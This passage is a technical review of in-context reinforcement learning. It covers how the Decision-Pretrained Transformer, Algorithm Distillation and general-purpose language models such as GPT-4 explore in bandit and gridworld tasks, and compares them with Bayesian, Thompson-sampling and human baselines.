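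Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and two variants without examining their internal states. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best arm from a history and in theory acts as a Thompson sampler. If its belief depends only on each arm's pull count and total reward, then changing the history without changing those figures shouldn't affect its choices. The researchers sorted histories by reward, and in some tests replaced an arm's individual rewards with values close to its average. Each test used 5,000 bandits. The transformer's choice probabilities shifted systematically in every test, as did those of the two variants, which also predict rewards.

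A Bayes-optimal agent would also pass this test, apart from ties, so the result is evidence against exact Bayesian updating of either kind. It doesn't show how large the departure is, because with 5,000 bandits even a small consistent shift can produce a tiny p-value (some were below 10⁻³⁰⁰). Sorted histories also differ from the training data, so a network could follow Bayes' rule closely on ordinary histories and still fail. Sensitivity to order was only part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues redesigned the transformer so that order could not matter, replacing the rewards still changed its choices.

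In a second test, the two variants generated imaginary future pulls and rewards. A Thompson sampler's probability of choosing an arm should stay the same on average over such futures, because a Bayesian can't expect its belief to move in a known direction. The variants failed this test in nearly every setting, although one of them had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling in Gaussian bandits. The test is specific to Thompson sampling, because a Bayes-optimal agent may plan to explore now and stop later, so its choice probabilities can change predictably.

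Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the closest parallel in large language models to the simulation test, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models long sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each move. The belief is the probability distribution over hidden states that an observer can calculate from the symbols. Balcells and colleagues then fitted linear probes, which try to recover the belief as a weighted sum of the language model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief, depending on the model and process.

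As with the untrained recurrent networks, a high probe score doesn't prove that a model computes the belief. Even when the input contained only short-range patterns, probes recovered much of the belief for three of the four representative processes, though for most processes they recovered more when the input came from the full process. Balcells and colleagues also edited the model's internal activity to match a different belief. The model's predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied, while substituting a random belief had no such effect. These edits resemble the translation from counts to memory that gave poorer results in the DeepMind networks. They may have worked only through the next-symbol probabilities, which are part of the belief, so they don't establish that the model uses the rest of it.

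These findings extend the evidence for Bayesian prediction to much larger models, but they provide little evidence about exploration. The language models' predictions did not affect what they observed next. Balcells and colleagues also selected processes that the models predicted well and fitted the main probes after at least 15,000 symbols. By then a model had largely identified the process, and the probed belief was about that process's current state. A bandit learner's belief is about which task it is in, and it must act while still uncertain about the task.

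Other work examines whether language models act on their beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) recovered both beliefs and intended choices from fine-tuned models. The recovered choices agreed with the Bayesian answer 87% of the time after Bayesian fine-tuning, up from 37% in the starting model. Models whose recovered choices were closer to the Bayesian policy also behaved more like it, but the accuracy of their recovered beliefs had no significant relation to their behaviour. According to the paper, this doesn't mean beliefs are irrelevant.

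Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar separation in gpt-oss-20b, a language model that had to collect a key and reach a goal in a small grid, choosing from four actions. Before the model began reasoning, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. But the model's actions often did not fit the beliefs and preferences that Okcu and colleagues inferred. Reasoning reduced this gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes recovered the model's location less accurately afterwards. The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45% after. The model could see the whole grid, so its mistakes did not come from failing to explore.

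## Transformers trained to imitate learning algorithms or optimal actions

A transformer can learn to solve new tasks from its context by training to predict recorded actions, as a language model learns to predict words, without any training on reward. In Algorithm Distillation, the actions come from another reinforcement learner that is gradually improving at a task. In the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), they are the best actions for the task, which are available to the training program but which the transformer must infer from its context. How the transformer explores depends largely on which of these it learns to predict.

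### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saved its whole learning history on each. They then trained a transformer to predict every action from what came before it. The loss is

−Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where n numbers the tasks, aₜ is the recorded action at step t, oₜ the current observation and hₜ₋₁ the history up to then. The source algorithm improves from episode to episode. If the context covers several episodes, the transformer therefore predicts best when it anticipates the next improvement.

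At test time the weights stay fixed and the context starts empty. The transformer acts, adds the result to its context and acts again. It acts like a beginner at first, then produces the actions of a more experienced learner as the context fills.

The bandit experiment used 10 arms, 100 pulls and UCB as the source algorithm. The good arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in a second test. Algorithm Distillation and RL² both learned bandits like those in training, but only Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed ones. UCB ignores the arms' numbers, so copying it doesn't require a preference for odd arms. RL² earned reward by relying on the pattern. A Bayes-optimal learner with the training distribution as its prior would also try the odd arms first, so some loss on reversed bandits is consistent with Bayes-optimality.

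The navigation tasks included Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal, and a harder 17 × 17 version. In another task, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door locations. In the Watermaze, the agent had to find a hidden platform using only images. Algorithm Distillation matched the final performance of RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it in the Watermaze.

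A transformer trained only on expert behaviour failed to explore in most of these tasks because expert records contain no exploration to copy. Near-optimal learning in Dark Room also required a context of two to four episodes.

The transformer also learned new tasks from less experience than its source algorithm needed. In the grid tasks, 100 copies of the source agent had learned in parallel and shared what they found. Each copy's record therefore shows faster progress than it could have made from its own experience alone, and the transformer learned to match that pace. Training on only every tenth episode of a single agent's record had a similar effect. The source algorithm still reached slightly higher final performance.

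### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built each training example by drawing a task, collecting a set of interactions with it, picking a state and labelling that state with the best action, a*. The interactions can be random, because the transformer doesn't learn to predict them. Its loss on one example is

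−Σⱼ log M(a* | s, Dⱼ)

where M is the transformer's predicted probability, s the chosen state and Dⱼ the first j interactions. The sum trains it to answer from little evidence as well as from a lot.

Given a fixed dataset from a new task, the trained model takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability. To learn a task with no initial data, it samples each action from its predicted probabilities and adds the results to its context.

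Lee and colleagues trained DPT on bandits with five arms, average rewards between 0 and 1, and normally distributed noise. Over 500 pulls on new bandits, its regret was about the same as that of UCB and Thompson sampling. It also handled noise levels absent from its training data, and rewards that were always either 0 or 1.

In another experiment, the arms shared a hidden structure, so pulling one gave information about the others. The training interactions came from a Thompson sampler that treated the arms as independent. DPT did much better than this sampler and nearly as well as LinUCB, a version of UCB that was given a description of the structure. DPT could surpass the sampler because it was trained to predict each task's optimal arm, not the arm the sampler chose.

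Lee and colleagues also used a 10 × 10 Dark Room with 100 steps per episode, and kept 20 of the 100 possible goals out of training. The random datasets contained an average reward of 1.1, and DPT used them to earn 61.5. An agent that knew the goal's location would earn about 92 for a typical goal. Part of the gap probably comes from datasets in which the random agent never reached the goal, because those don't reveal where it is.

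When DPT explored the room itself, it solved tasks faster than Algorithm Distillation and reached a higher final return than RL². But RL² had only four episodes to adapt, the same number as in its training, while DPT had up to 40. The RL² network was also small, so the result doesn't show that training by imitation leads to better exploration than training on reward.

Optimal labels are often unavailable, so Lee and colleagues also trained DPT on labels and interactions from agents trained on each task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. DPT did about as well as it had with optimal labels and still better than Algorithm Distillation.

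### Why predicting the best action gives Thompson sampling

Take all the training examples with the same history h. Arm a is the label in a fraction P(a is best | h) of them, so the average loss on these examples is

−Σₐ P(a is best | h) log M(a | h)

The expected training loss is smallest when the transformer's probability M(a | h) equals P(a is best | h) for every arm. If an arm is best in 20% of the training examples with history h, the transformer should give it a probability of 0.2.

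The examples come from the training distribution, so P(a is best | h) is the probability that a Bayesian learner with that distribution as its prior would assign. This requires that the recorded actions were chosen using no information about the task beyond what is in the record, a condition Lee and colleagues call compliance. The probabilities of those actions then cancel in Bayes' rule, as the probabilities of the policy's own actions do in reward training.

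At test time the transformer samples an arm from its prediction, so it picks each arm with the probability that the arm is best, as Thompson sampling does. It does not draw a task explicitly, and *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) calls this implicit posterior sampling.

Lee and colleagues proved that DPT and posterior sampling choose actions with the same probabilities if the transformer fits the training distribution perfectly. For tasks with several steps per episode, their proof covers a modified DPT that also takes the earlier states and actions of the current episode as input, which lets it act on the same guess about the task throughout the episode. The version they tested lacks this input and only approximates posterior sampling.

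A two-armed bandit shows how Thompson sampling differs from the Bayes-optimal policy. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.3. The other arm gives 1 on every pull in 20% of tasks and 0 on every pull in the rest, so one pull reveals which kind it is. The learner has ten pulls.

Trying the unknown arm yields 0.2 on average, which is 0.1 less than the safe arm. Afterwards the learner knows which arm is better and averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 per pull. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore tries the unknown arm immediately, for an expected total of 0.2 + 9 × 0.44 = 4.16.

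A perfectly trained DPT tries the unknown arm with probability 0.2. If it takes the safe arm, it learns nothing, so the probability is still 0.2 on the next pull, and in 11% of runs it never tries the unknown arm. When there is only one pull to make, exploring has no later benefit, but DPT still explores with probability 0.2.

| Policy | Expected total, ten pulls | Expected reward, one pull |
|---|---|---|
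| Bayes-optimal | 4.16 | 0.30 |
| Perfect DPT, sampling its action (Thompson sampling) | 3.69 | 0.28 |
| Perfect DPT, taking its most probable action | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Knows the task | 4.40 | 0.44 |

Over ten pulls, DPT has about three times the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy. More data or a larger network would not help, because even a perfect fit to the training labels gets a reward of only 3.69. The label is the best arm, which doesn't depend on how many pulls remain. DPT explores only because it samples its actions, and if it took the most probable action instead, it would never try the unknown arm.

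The difference is greater when the most informative action is never the best one. In Wang and colleagues' 11-arm bandit, the informative arm would never appear as a label, so a perfectly trained DPT would never pull it.

### Which algorithms imitation can reproduce

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, derived one result that covers both methods. A transformer trained on actions labelled by any expert imitates the expert's average choice given only the history so far, even if the expert knows the task or sees the whole run in advance. If the expert is a learning algorithm that uses the same history, this average is the algorithm's behaviour, as in Algorithm Distillation. If the expert knows the best action, the average is Thompson sampling.

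They also bounded how far the learned policy's expected total reward J can be from that of its target. When each reward is between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|J(learned) − J(target)| ≤ c T² √ρ × (√(log(N T/δ)/n) + √ε)

Here T is the length of a run, n is the number of recorded runs, and c is a constant. N measures how many different policies the transformer can express, and ε measures how far the best of them is from the target. The bound applies in both directions, so as n grows and ε shrinks, the transformer can be neither much worse nor much better than its target. Lin and colleagues conclude that if the source in Algorithm Distillation performs badly, the transformer will not perform well, however many recorded runs it is trained on.

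The factor ρ measures how much the target's own histories differ from the recorded ones. It is 1 in Algorithm Distillation, where the two are the same, but in DPT it can grow exponentially with the number of pulls, T. With five arms, uniformly random data and a deterministic target, ρ is 5^T, or about 10 million after ten pulls. DPT learned well from random data in practice, so the bound can be very pessimistic.

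Separate proofs show that transformers can approximate LinUCB, Thompson sampling for linear bandits, and UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm for small MDPs. For LinUCB, successive layers take gradient descent steps to estimate how the arms' features affect reward. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, and the imitation bound assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss.

Lin and colleagues tested the theory with one small architecture and two kinds of label. Trained on LinUCB's choices in a linear bandit, the transformer had about the same regret as LinUCB and less than Thompson sampling. Trained on optimal actions in a bandit with five arms and rewards of 0 or 1, it had about the same regret as Thompson sampling, which did worse than UCB there. The transformer therefore inherited Thompson sampling's weakness even though every label was correct. Duan and colleagues also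 found that Thompson sampling did worse than UCB with five arms and 100 pulls.

Trained models only approximate this equivalence. Chen and colleagues also compared DPT with Thompson sampling directly in Gaussian bandits and found a gap.

### Poor data and unfamiliar tasks

Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, attribute much of the problem with imitated algorithms to gradual updates. A standard algorithm changes its policy a little at a time, so it can keep making a mistake after its data show a better option. A transformer that imitates it learns the same delay. Son, Lee and Kim therefore also train the transformer to predict the environment, so that it can simulate the results of possible actions and choose a different action from the source algorithm when another looks better.

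Collecting learning histories also takes a lot of resources. *Vintix* (2025) replaces them with artificial histories made by adding noise to an agent's actions. A transformer trained on these can still learn to improve in context, but if it copied them faithfully, it would explore by deviating at random, regardless of what it still needed to find out.

Even high-quality data can mislead DPT. Lee and colleagues trained a second model on datasets that favoured the best arm, which breaks the compliance condition because the choices reflect knowledge of the task. The model learned to favour arms that appear often, which helped on new datasets that contained expert choices. Such a model could be unreliable when it collects its own data, because it might treat its own early choices as expert choices.

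The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is mixed. DPT handled new noise levels and Algorithm Distillation handled the reversed bandits, but in early experiments Lin and colleagues found that their transformers did badly with shifted reward distributions or longer runs. Lee and colleagues' regret bound for DPT allows some shift between training and test tasks. If no task is more than C times as common in testing as in training, the bound grows by a factor of C. For a change like the one in the reversed bandits, where the share of tasks with even-numbered good arms rose from 5% to 95%, C would be 19. If a test task never occurred in training, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

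*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) gives a more favourable result for regression, where the transformer predicts a number from examples. Only one part of its error bound depends on the distribution shift, and a larger transformer with more training data can make that part arbitrarily small. Bandits are harder because a learner's wrong belief also affects which data it collects next.

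### Replacing the imitation target with reward

Later work keeps the recorded data but trains the transformer to estimate the long-run reward of each action. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) argues that this approach uses poor data more efficiently and needs neither complete learning histories nor optimal labels. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) reports better results than imitation when the recorded actions were random or suboptimal. The transformer can still overestimate the reward of actions that are rare or missing in the data.

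Reward targets may also improve exploration because a value that includes later rewards can reflect the benefit of the information an action provides, unlike a label for the best arm. Consistent with this, Rentschler and Roberts' Q-learning agent beat Thompson sampling on a three-arm bandit, although its test context included random episodes, so the comparison isn't clean.

Imitation can still produce near-optimal exploration if the source explores near-optimally, as when Duan and colleagues trained a network to copy the Gittins policy. Researchers have since used imitation to teach language models to explore like UCB. Good enough sources are hard to find for larger tasks, because near-optimal policies are practical to compute only for bandits and other small problems. On those larger tasks, the quality of the source doesn't limit training on reward, but such training may not find a policy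 as good as the best one available to copy.

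## Language models in bandit problems without exploration training

General-purpose language models learn mostly from text, unlike the transformers in the previous section, which learned from recorded decisions. The models in this section had no training aimed at exploration, but they can still play a bandit. A program describes the problem in a prompt, adds the results so far before each choice, and treats the model's answer as the next arm to pull. The weights stay fixed, so any exploration must come from abilities the model already has.

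### GPT-4 on a five-armed bandit

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested three models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a compressed 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In their main problem, one of five arms succeeded with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. A run lasted 100 pulls. An easier version had four arms, one with a success probability of 0.75 and three with 0.25.

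The researchers varied the prompt in five ways:

- The arms were either buttons to press or advertisements to show to users.
- The instructions were either neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
- The history was either a raw list of every pull or a summary with each arm's number of pulls and average reward.
- The model had to name either one arm or a probability for each arm, from which the program then drew.
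- The model either answered at once or reasoned in writing first.

These options give 32 prompts. For single-arm answers, the researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 0 the output is essentially deterministic, so exploration can't come from random variation in the answers. GPT-4 often left out the reasoning it was asked for, so the researchers repeated the request at the end of some of its prompts.

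Each pull takes a separate query, which makes such experiments expensive. The GPT-3.5 tests took about 200,000 queries. GPT-4 cost roughly ten times as much per query, so its main results come from ten configurations with only ten runs each.

With so few runs, reward is a poor measure of how well a model explores. Always pulling the best arm yields 60 successes on average and choosing at random yields 44, but chance typically shifts a single run's total by about 5. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for two patterns that predict poor results in longer runs.

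A suffix failure here is a run in which the model never chose the best arm in the second half. In the other failure, uniform choice, the model keeps spreading its pulls over all the arms without settling on the better ones. Uniform choice is measured by multiplying the share of pulls that went to the least-chosen arm by the number of arms. The result is 1 if every arm gets the same number of pulls and 0 if some arm gets none. Another measure is how often each learner chose an arm with the highest average reward so far.

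The table gives the results for GPT-4 with buttons. The temperature is 0 unless otherwise noted. The last column converts the reported medians into successes per 100 pulls, rounded to the nearest half. Each baseline algorithm had 1,000 runs.

| Learner or prompt | Suffix failures | Uniformity | Greedy choices | Median successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 49.5 |
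| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 51 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 48 |
| Basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 52.5 |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% | 54 |
| Basic, answers with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 46.5 |
| Basic plus reasoning | 50% | 0.09 | 78% | 47 |
| Basic plus summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 52 |
| Basic plus hint | 70% | 0.05 | 59% | 49 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 0.09 | 93% | 53.5 |
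| The same, temperature 1 | 20% | 0.19 | 88% | 45.5 |
| The same, answers with probabilities | 0% | 0.49 | 49% | 47.5 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning with a reminder | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 49.5 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm about as often as the greedy algorithm did. In each run, it tended to either settle on the best arm very quickly or hardly ever pull it. A run that finds the best arm by luck loses little reward to exploration, which may explain why the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB even though it failed in half of its runs.

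Adding reasoning, a summary or a hint alone did not remove the suffix failures. With a summary, GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like a greedy learner. Asking for probabilities removed the failures, but GPT-4 then spread its pulls too evenly. In separate tests with 200 pulls, this tendency did not fade over time, and GPT-4 earned much less reward than the baseline algorithms.

Only the last configuration in the table avoided both failures, and its pattern of choices was closest to Thompson sampling. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did worse still. On the easier bandit, most GPT-4 configurations avoided suffix failures and earned high rewards, but mostly by choosing greedily.

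### How much the failure rates prove

Ten runs are too few to measure a failure rate precisely. Five failures in ten runs are consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 81%, and no failures in ten runs are consistent with a rate as high as 26%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore tested the successful configuration again in 40 runs of 200 pulls, alongside a version with the raw history instead of the summary. Suffix failures occurred in 3% of runs with the summary (about one run) and 12% without it (about five). A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the summary mattered.

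The version that failed more often had a higher median reward, with about 106 successes in 200 pulls, compared with 102 for the successful configuration and 104 for the greedy algorithm. These differences are small compared with the noise, and bad failures in a minority of runs have little effect on a median. Still, the configuration counts as successful because GPT-4 would probably find the best arm in a long enough run, which doesn't show that it struck the right balance between exploration and exploitation for 200 pulls.

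The study also has no Bayes-optimal baseline. An optimal learner's suffix-failure rate might be well above UCB's 2% in this problem, because the arms are hard to tell apart and 100 pulls leave little time to benefit from finding the best one. If a learner never pulls the best arm in the second half of a run, and this happens in half its runs, it loses about 5 successes per run on average as a result. UCB's median was about 9 successes below the 60 expected from always pulling the best arm, so a loss of 5 doesn't by itself rule out near-optimal behaviour. The Gittins index, which Duan and colleagues used as a benchmark, would have been a useful comparison, but it would require assuming a prior over success rates, because the prompts don't give one.

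A longer test gives stronger evidence of a real failure. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 pulled the best arm only a handful of times in more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 pulls long. Always pulling the best arm would have given 300 successes on average, and each of those runs fell nearly 100 short. UCB and Thompson sampling got substantially more successes than GPT-4, so better exploration was possible.

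### Reading the history and deciding to explore

A learner can fail on a bandit either because it doesn't explore or because it can't work out from the history which arm looks best. GPT-4 with the basic prompt chose the arm with the highest average reward only 52% of the time, so it wasn't simply failing as a greedy learner would. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to separate the two problems by giving GPT-3.5 ready-made histories of 30 pulls and asking for a single choice. The results depended heavily on which algorithm had produced the histories, even for the baselines. UCB chose a least-pulled arm in 46% of cases after random histories, but in only 9% after histories it had produced itself. With two of the four prompts, GPT-3.5's choices fell within the range of the baselines, even though both prompts failed in full runs.

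Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploitation separately from exploration. They generated complete histories for five arms, with the same number of results for each, and asked the model to pick the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse when the histories were longer and when the top two arms were closer together. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. Newer models can therefore identify the best arm from a raw list of results, at least in a simple bandit, while GPT-4 had needed a summary.

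This removes one cause of GPT-4's failures, but a model can score perfectly on exploitation puzzles and still be a greedy learner that doesn't explore. GPT-4 was nearly greedy when it had the summary.

Exploitation is also harder when the best arm depends on context, such as which user is visiting a website. There may then be no short summary to put in the prompt. In one set of tests by Harris and Slivkins, the expected reward of each arm was a linear function of two numbers that changed every round. GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size. GPT-4 did better than GPT-5.2 when it could write and run Python code, but the experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, instead of a few dollars and under five minutes. No configuration beat a simple linear regression, even in a task with text descriptions and non-linear rewards, where the regression was right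 only 70% of the time.

The same study found language models more useful for another kind of exploration. When there are too many possible actions to try, such as all possible titles for a scientific paper, a model can use its general knowledge to suggest a few sensible candidates. An ordinary bandit algorithm then tests them and decides how often to try the uncertain ones. This worked much better than baselines that did not use a language model.

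Small changes in the instructions can also affect exploration. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) told models to maximize reward either by pulling the arm with the highest chance of success or by finding out which arm that was. The bandits had three or five arms, with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Models with the first instruction often committed early to an inferior arm. The second led to better exploration, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret. In two-armed bandits, GPT-4 with the second instruction was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling when the success rates differed by at least 0.4, but did poorly when they differed by 0.2.

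Krishnamurthy and colleagues' hint did not help in the same way. When they added it to the basic prompt, seven of ten runs ended in suffix failures, compared with five of ten without it. The samples are too small to show that the hint did harm, but they don't support the idea that GPT-4 could already explore and only needed a reminder. The effects of prompt changes also seem to depend on one another. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a study by Chanwoo Park and colleagues in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o succeeded on the same hard bandit with a prompt that asked for reasoning and probabilities and also adjusted past rewards for the probability of choosing each arm. Without the adjustment, GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures.

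Sasso and colleagues found similar limits in a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. With minimal instructions, the models often returned to cells they had already searched. Telling them to use their record of visited cells improved the search but did not fully solve the problem.

### Comparisons with people

People are an interesting comparison for language models because they explore reasonably well without calculating an exact policy. Psychologists distinguish random exploration, where choices vary unpredictably regardless of what the learner still needs to find out, from directed exploration, where people favour options because they are uncertain about them.

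*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of exploration. The researchers used existing data from 45 people on a two-armed bandit and 31 people on a four-armed one, and gave the same tasks to language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Some models had a reasoning mode whose length the researchers could control, and they asked the others to think out loud.

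The analysis assumes that a learner gives each arm k a score and chooses arms with higher scores more often:

probability of arm k ∝ exp(β[Q + φS + ρR])

Q is the arm's estimated reward and S is the uncertainty about it, both from a standard Bayesian calculation. R is 1 if the learner chose the arm last time and 0 otherwise. A low β means more random choices, a high φ more directed exploration, and a high ρ more repetition. These parameters summarize behaviour and needn't correspond to anything a model computes. They also can't be used to show that a learner is Bayes-optimal, because φ is fixed for the whole task, while the value of information falls as the remaining pulls run out.

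In the two-armed task, each arm's average reward stayed fixed for ten pulls. Models without reasoning chose more randomly than people and showed less directed exploration. Reasoning generally made their behavior more like people's, and OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort showed more directed exploration than people did. These differences had little effect on performance, as regret differed between the learners by only about the amount that one wrong choice adds.

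That is partly because the task needs little exploration. The arms' average rewards vary with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so after one pull of each arm, the higher result comes from the better arm about 90% of the time. A learner that tries both arms once and then chooses greedily will usually do well.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the models for 300 pulls, and regret in the more advanced reasoning modes came close to UCB's. A separate analysis estimated how quickly each model reduced its exploration. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely reduced their random choices, whereas o3-mini stopped exploring too early. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning came closest to the analysis's ideal rate, which is based on how regret grows in very long runs and not on the Bayes-optimal policy. Changing the temperature made no systematic difference, so the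 effect of reasoning is unlikely to come from randomness in the output.

The four-armed task was much harder because the average rewards drifted over 300 pulls. An arm that is bad now may become the best later, so the learner has to try it again. People had the lowest regret. The models tended to commit to an arm early, with exploitation peaking around pull 50, and then adjusted as the rewards changed. Reasoning lowered their regret considerably. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to people and did better than the standard algorithms.

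But even with reasoning, the models showed almost no effective directed exploration in this task. Beating UCB and Thompson sampling is also weaker evidence here than in a fixed bandit, because the standard versions of both are designed for arms that don't change. None of the comparisons includes an optimal learner, which would take the drift into account and return to a neglected arm when the possible benefit outweighed the reward it might give up.

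### Choosing what to sample

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) compared people and models with an exact optimum. Their task has four buttons. One shows red with probability 0.9, and the others show red or green with equal probability. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which one is biased. The program hides up to three buttons in each round, so the player can't always repeat the last choice.

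Only the final answer is scored in this task, so the player, unlike in a bandit, gives up no immediate reward to gain information. The task therefore separates the skill of choosing informative samples from the skill of interpreting them correctly, which a bandit score combines.

The choice of which button to sample affects the chance of guessing correctly. If button A shows red on the first sample, its probability of being the biased button rises from 25% to 37.5%, and each of the others falls to about 21%. With one sample left, trying button B cannot improve the guess. Even if B shows red, it only becomes as likely as A, so the overall chance of guessing correctly stays at 37.5%. Sampling A again raises that chance to 44%, because a red result makes A more likely and a green result makes each of the other buttons more likely than A.

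Guiomar and colleagues calculated the optimal policy for every game length. At each step, the policy samples the available button that is most likely to be biased, and at the end it chooses the most likely one. This policy succeeds in 67.8% of games on average. The 46 people who completed all 100 games were right about 61% of the time, and the best language model, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning, did about as well as they did.

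People lost 1.5 percentage points through poor sampling and 5.8 through poor conclusions. The eight models with extended reasoning lost an average of 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through conclusions. Every language model lost more through sampling than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition.

Extended reasoning improved the models' conclusions much more than their sampling. Across the eight models tested with both low and high reasoning effort, it reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 points and the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Shorter reasoning about sampling doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the open model gpt-oss-20b produced about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning for sampling rounds, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for final answers. The difference also remained when the researchers excluded games in which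 a model had tried to sample a hidden button.

Extended reasoning had a large effect on GPT-5, even on its sampling. Without it, GPT-5 sampled almost independently of the evidence, and the buttons it chose had about a 25% probability of being biased, the chance level. With extended reasoning, this probability rose to 61% by the end of 15-round games. For its final answers, the probability was 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it. An optimal player would choose the button most likely to be biased both when sampling and when answering, so GPT-5 could evidently identify likely buttons at the end that it had not reliably chosen to sample.

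In a memory model fitted to the choices, weaker language models tended either to give too much weight to early evidence or to forget it, while the best ones weighed all of it nearly equally. In one game, the evidence favoured button C until around round 11, then button A. With high reasoning effort, the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b moved, after a short delay, from a pattern associated with choosing C to one associated with choosing A. With low effort, it stayed near the C pattern. This is a single example and the link is only a correlation, but it fits the finding that reasoning improves how models use evidence.

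These results make it harder to attribute poor exploration entirely to a preference for immediate reward, because this task offered no immediate reward and the models still chose less informative samples than people did. The result may not carry over directly to bandits. The optimal player in this task samples the button it already thinks most likely, whereas the most informative arm in a bandit may look worse than the arm that currently seems best.

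### Names and reward signs

Conventional bandit algorithms receive only numbers, but a language model also receives the names of the options. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested whether these names affect exploration. It used three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main comparison, each arm always gave exactly its average, so pulling every arm once was enough to identify the best one.

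Some arm names stated a rank ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"). Others were positive, neutral or negative words, or descriptions such as productive grassland and arid desert, where the better choice could be guessed from general knowledge. In the misleading version, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst arms. Random strings were the control. The scenarios were an explicit bandit, a farm and a clothing recommender. The prompt was adapted from Krishnamurthy and colleagues' successful one and included a summary of the results so far.

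The table shows regret in the clothing scenario, averaged over ten runs. Regret is scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB's regret was 0.15.

| Names | Qwen3-32B, helpful | Qwen3-32B, misleading | OLMo-3.1 32B, helpful | OLMo-3.1 32B, misleading | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, helpful | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
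| Ranks | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| General knowledge | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Positive or negative words | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | – | 0.47 | – | 0.15 | – |

With misleading ranks, OLMo chose the worst arm on every pull of every run. Qwen3 was almost as bad with ranks, although it explored about as well as UCB when the names were random strings. Gemini usually tried all the arms regardless of their names. It failed mainly with general-knowledge names in the clothing scenario, where the prompt also described the user's preferences and the climate.

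Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the names as a departure from rational, reward-driven choice, which is right only if the learner has no reason to think names carry information. Outside an experiment, an option called "Highest" probably is the highest, and a Bayes-optimal learner would include this in its prior. It would pull that arm first and might never try the others.

OLMo's choices could be optimal for a learner that is more than 90% sure the arms' names are correct. This estimate assumes a run of ten pulls, because UCB's regret of 0.15 is the regret from trying each arm once in a run of that length. It also assumes that the learner thinks the names are either correct or reversed, and can't tell which from the size of the first reward. After one pull of "Highest", nine pulls remain. Testing "Lowest" then loses 50 once if the names are correct, and gains 50 on each of the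 nine remaining pulls if they are reversed, so the test is worthwhile below 90% confidence. OLMo's choices would still be a poor way to handle names that might mislead.

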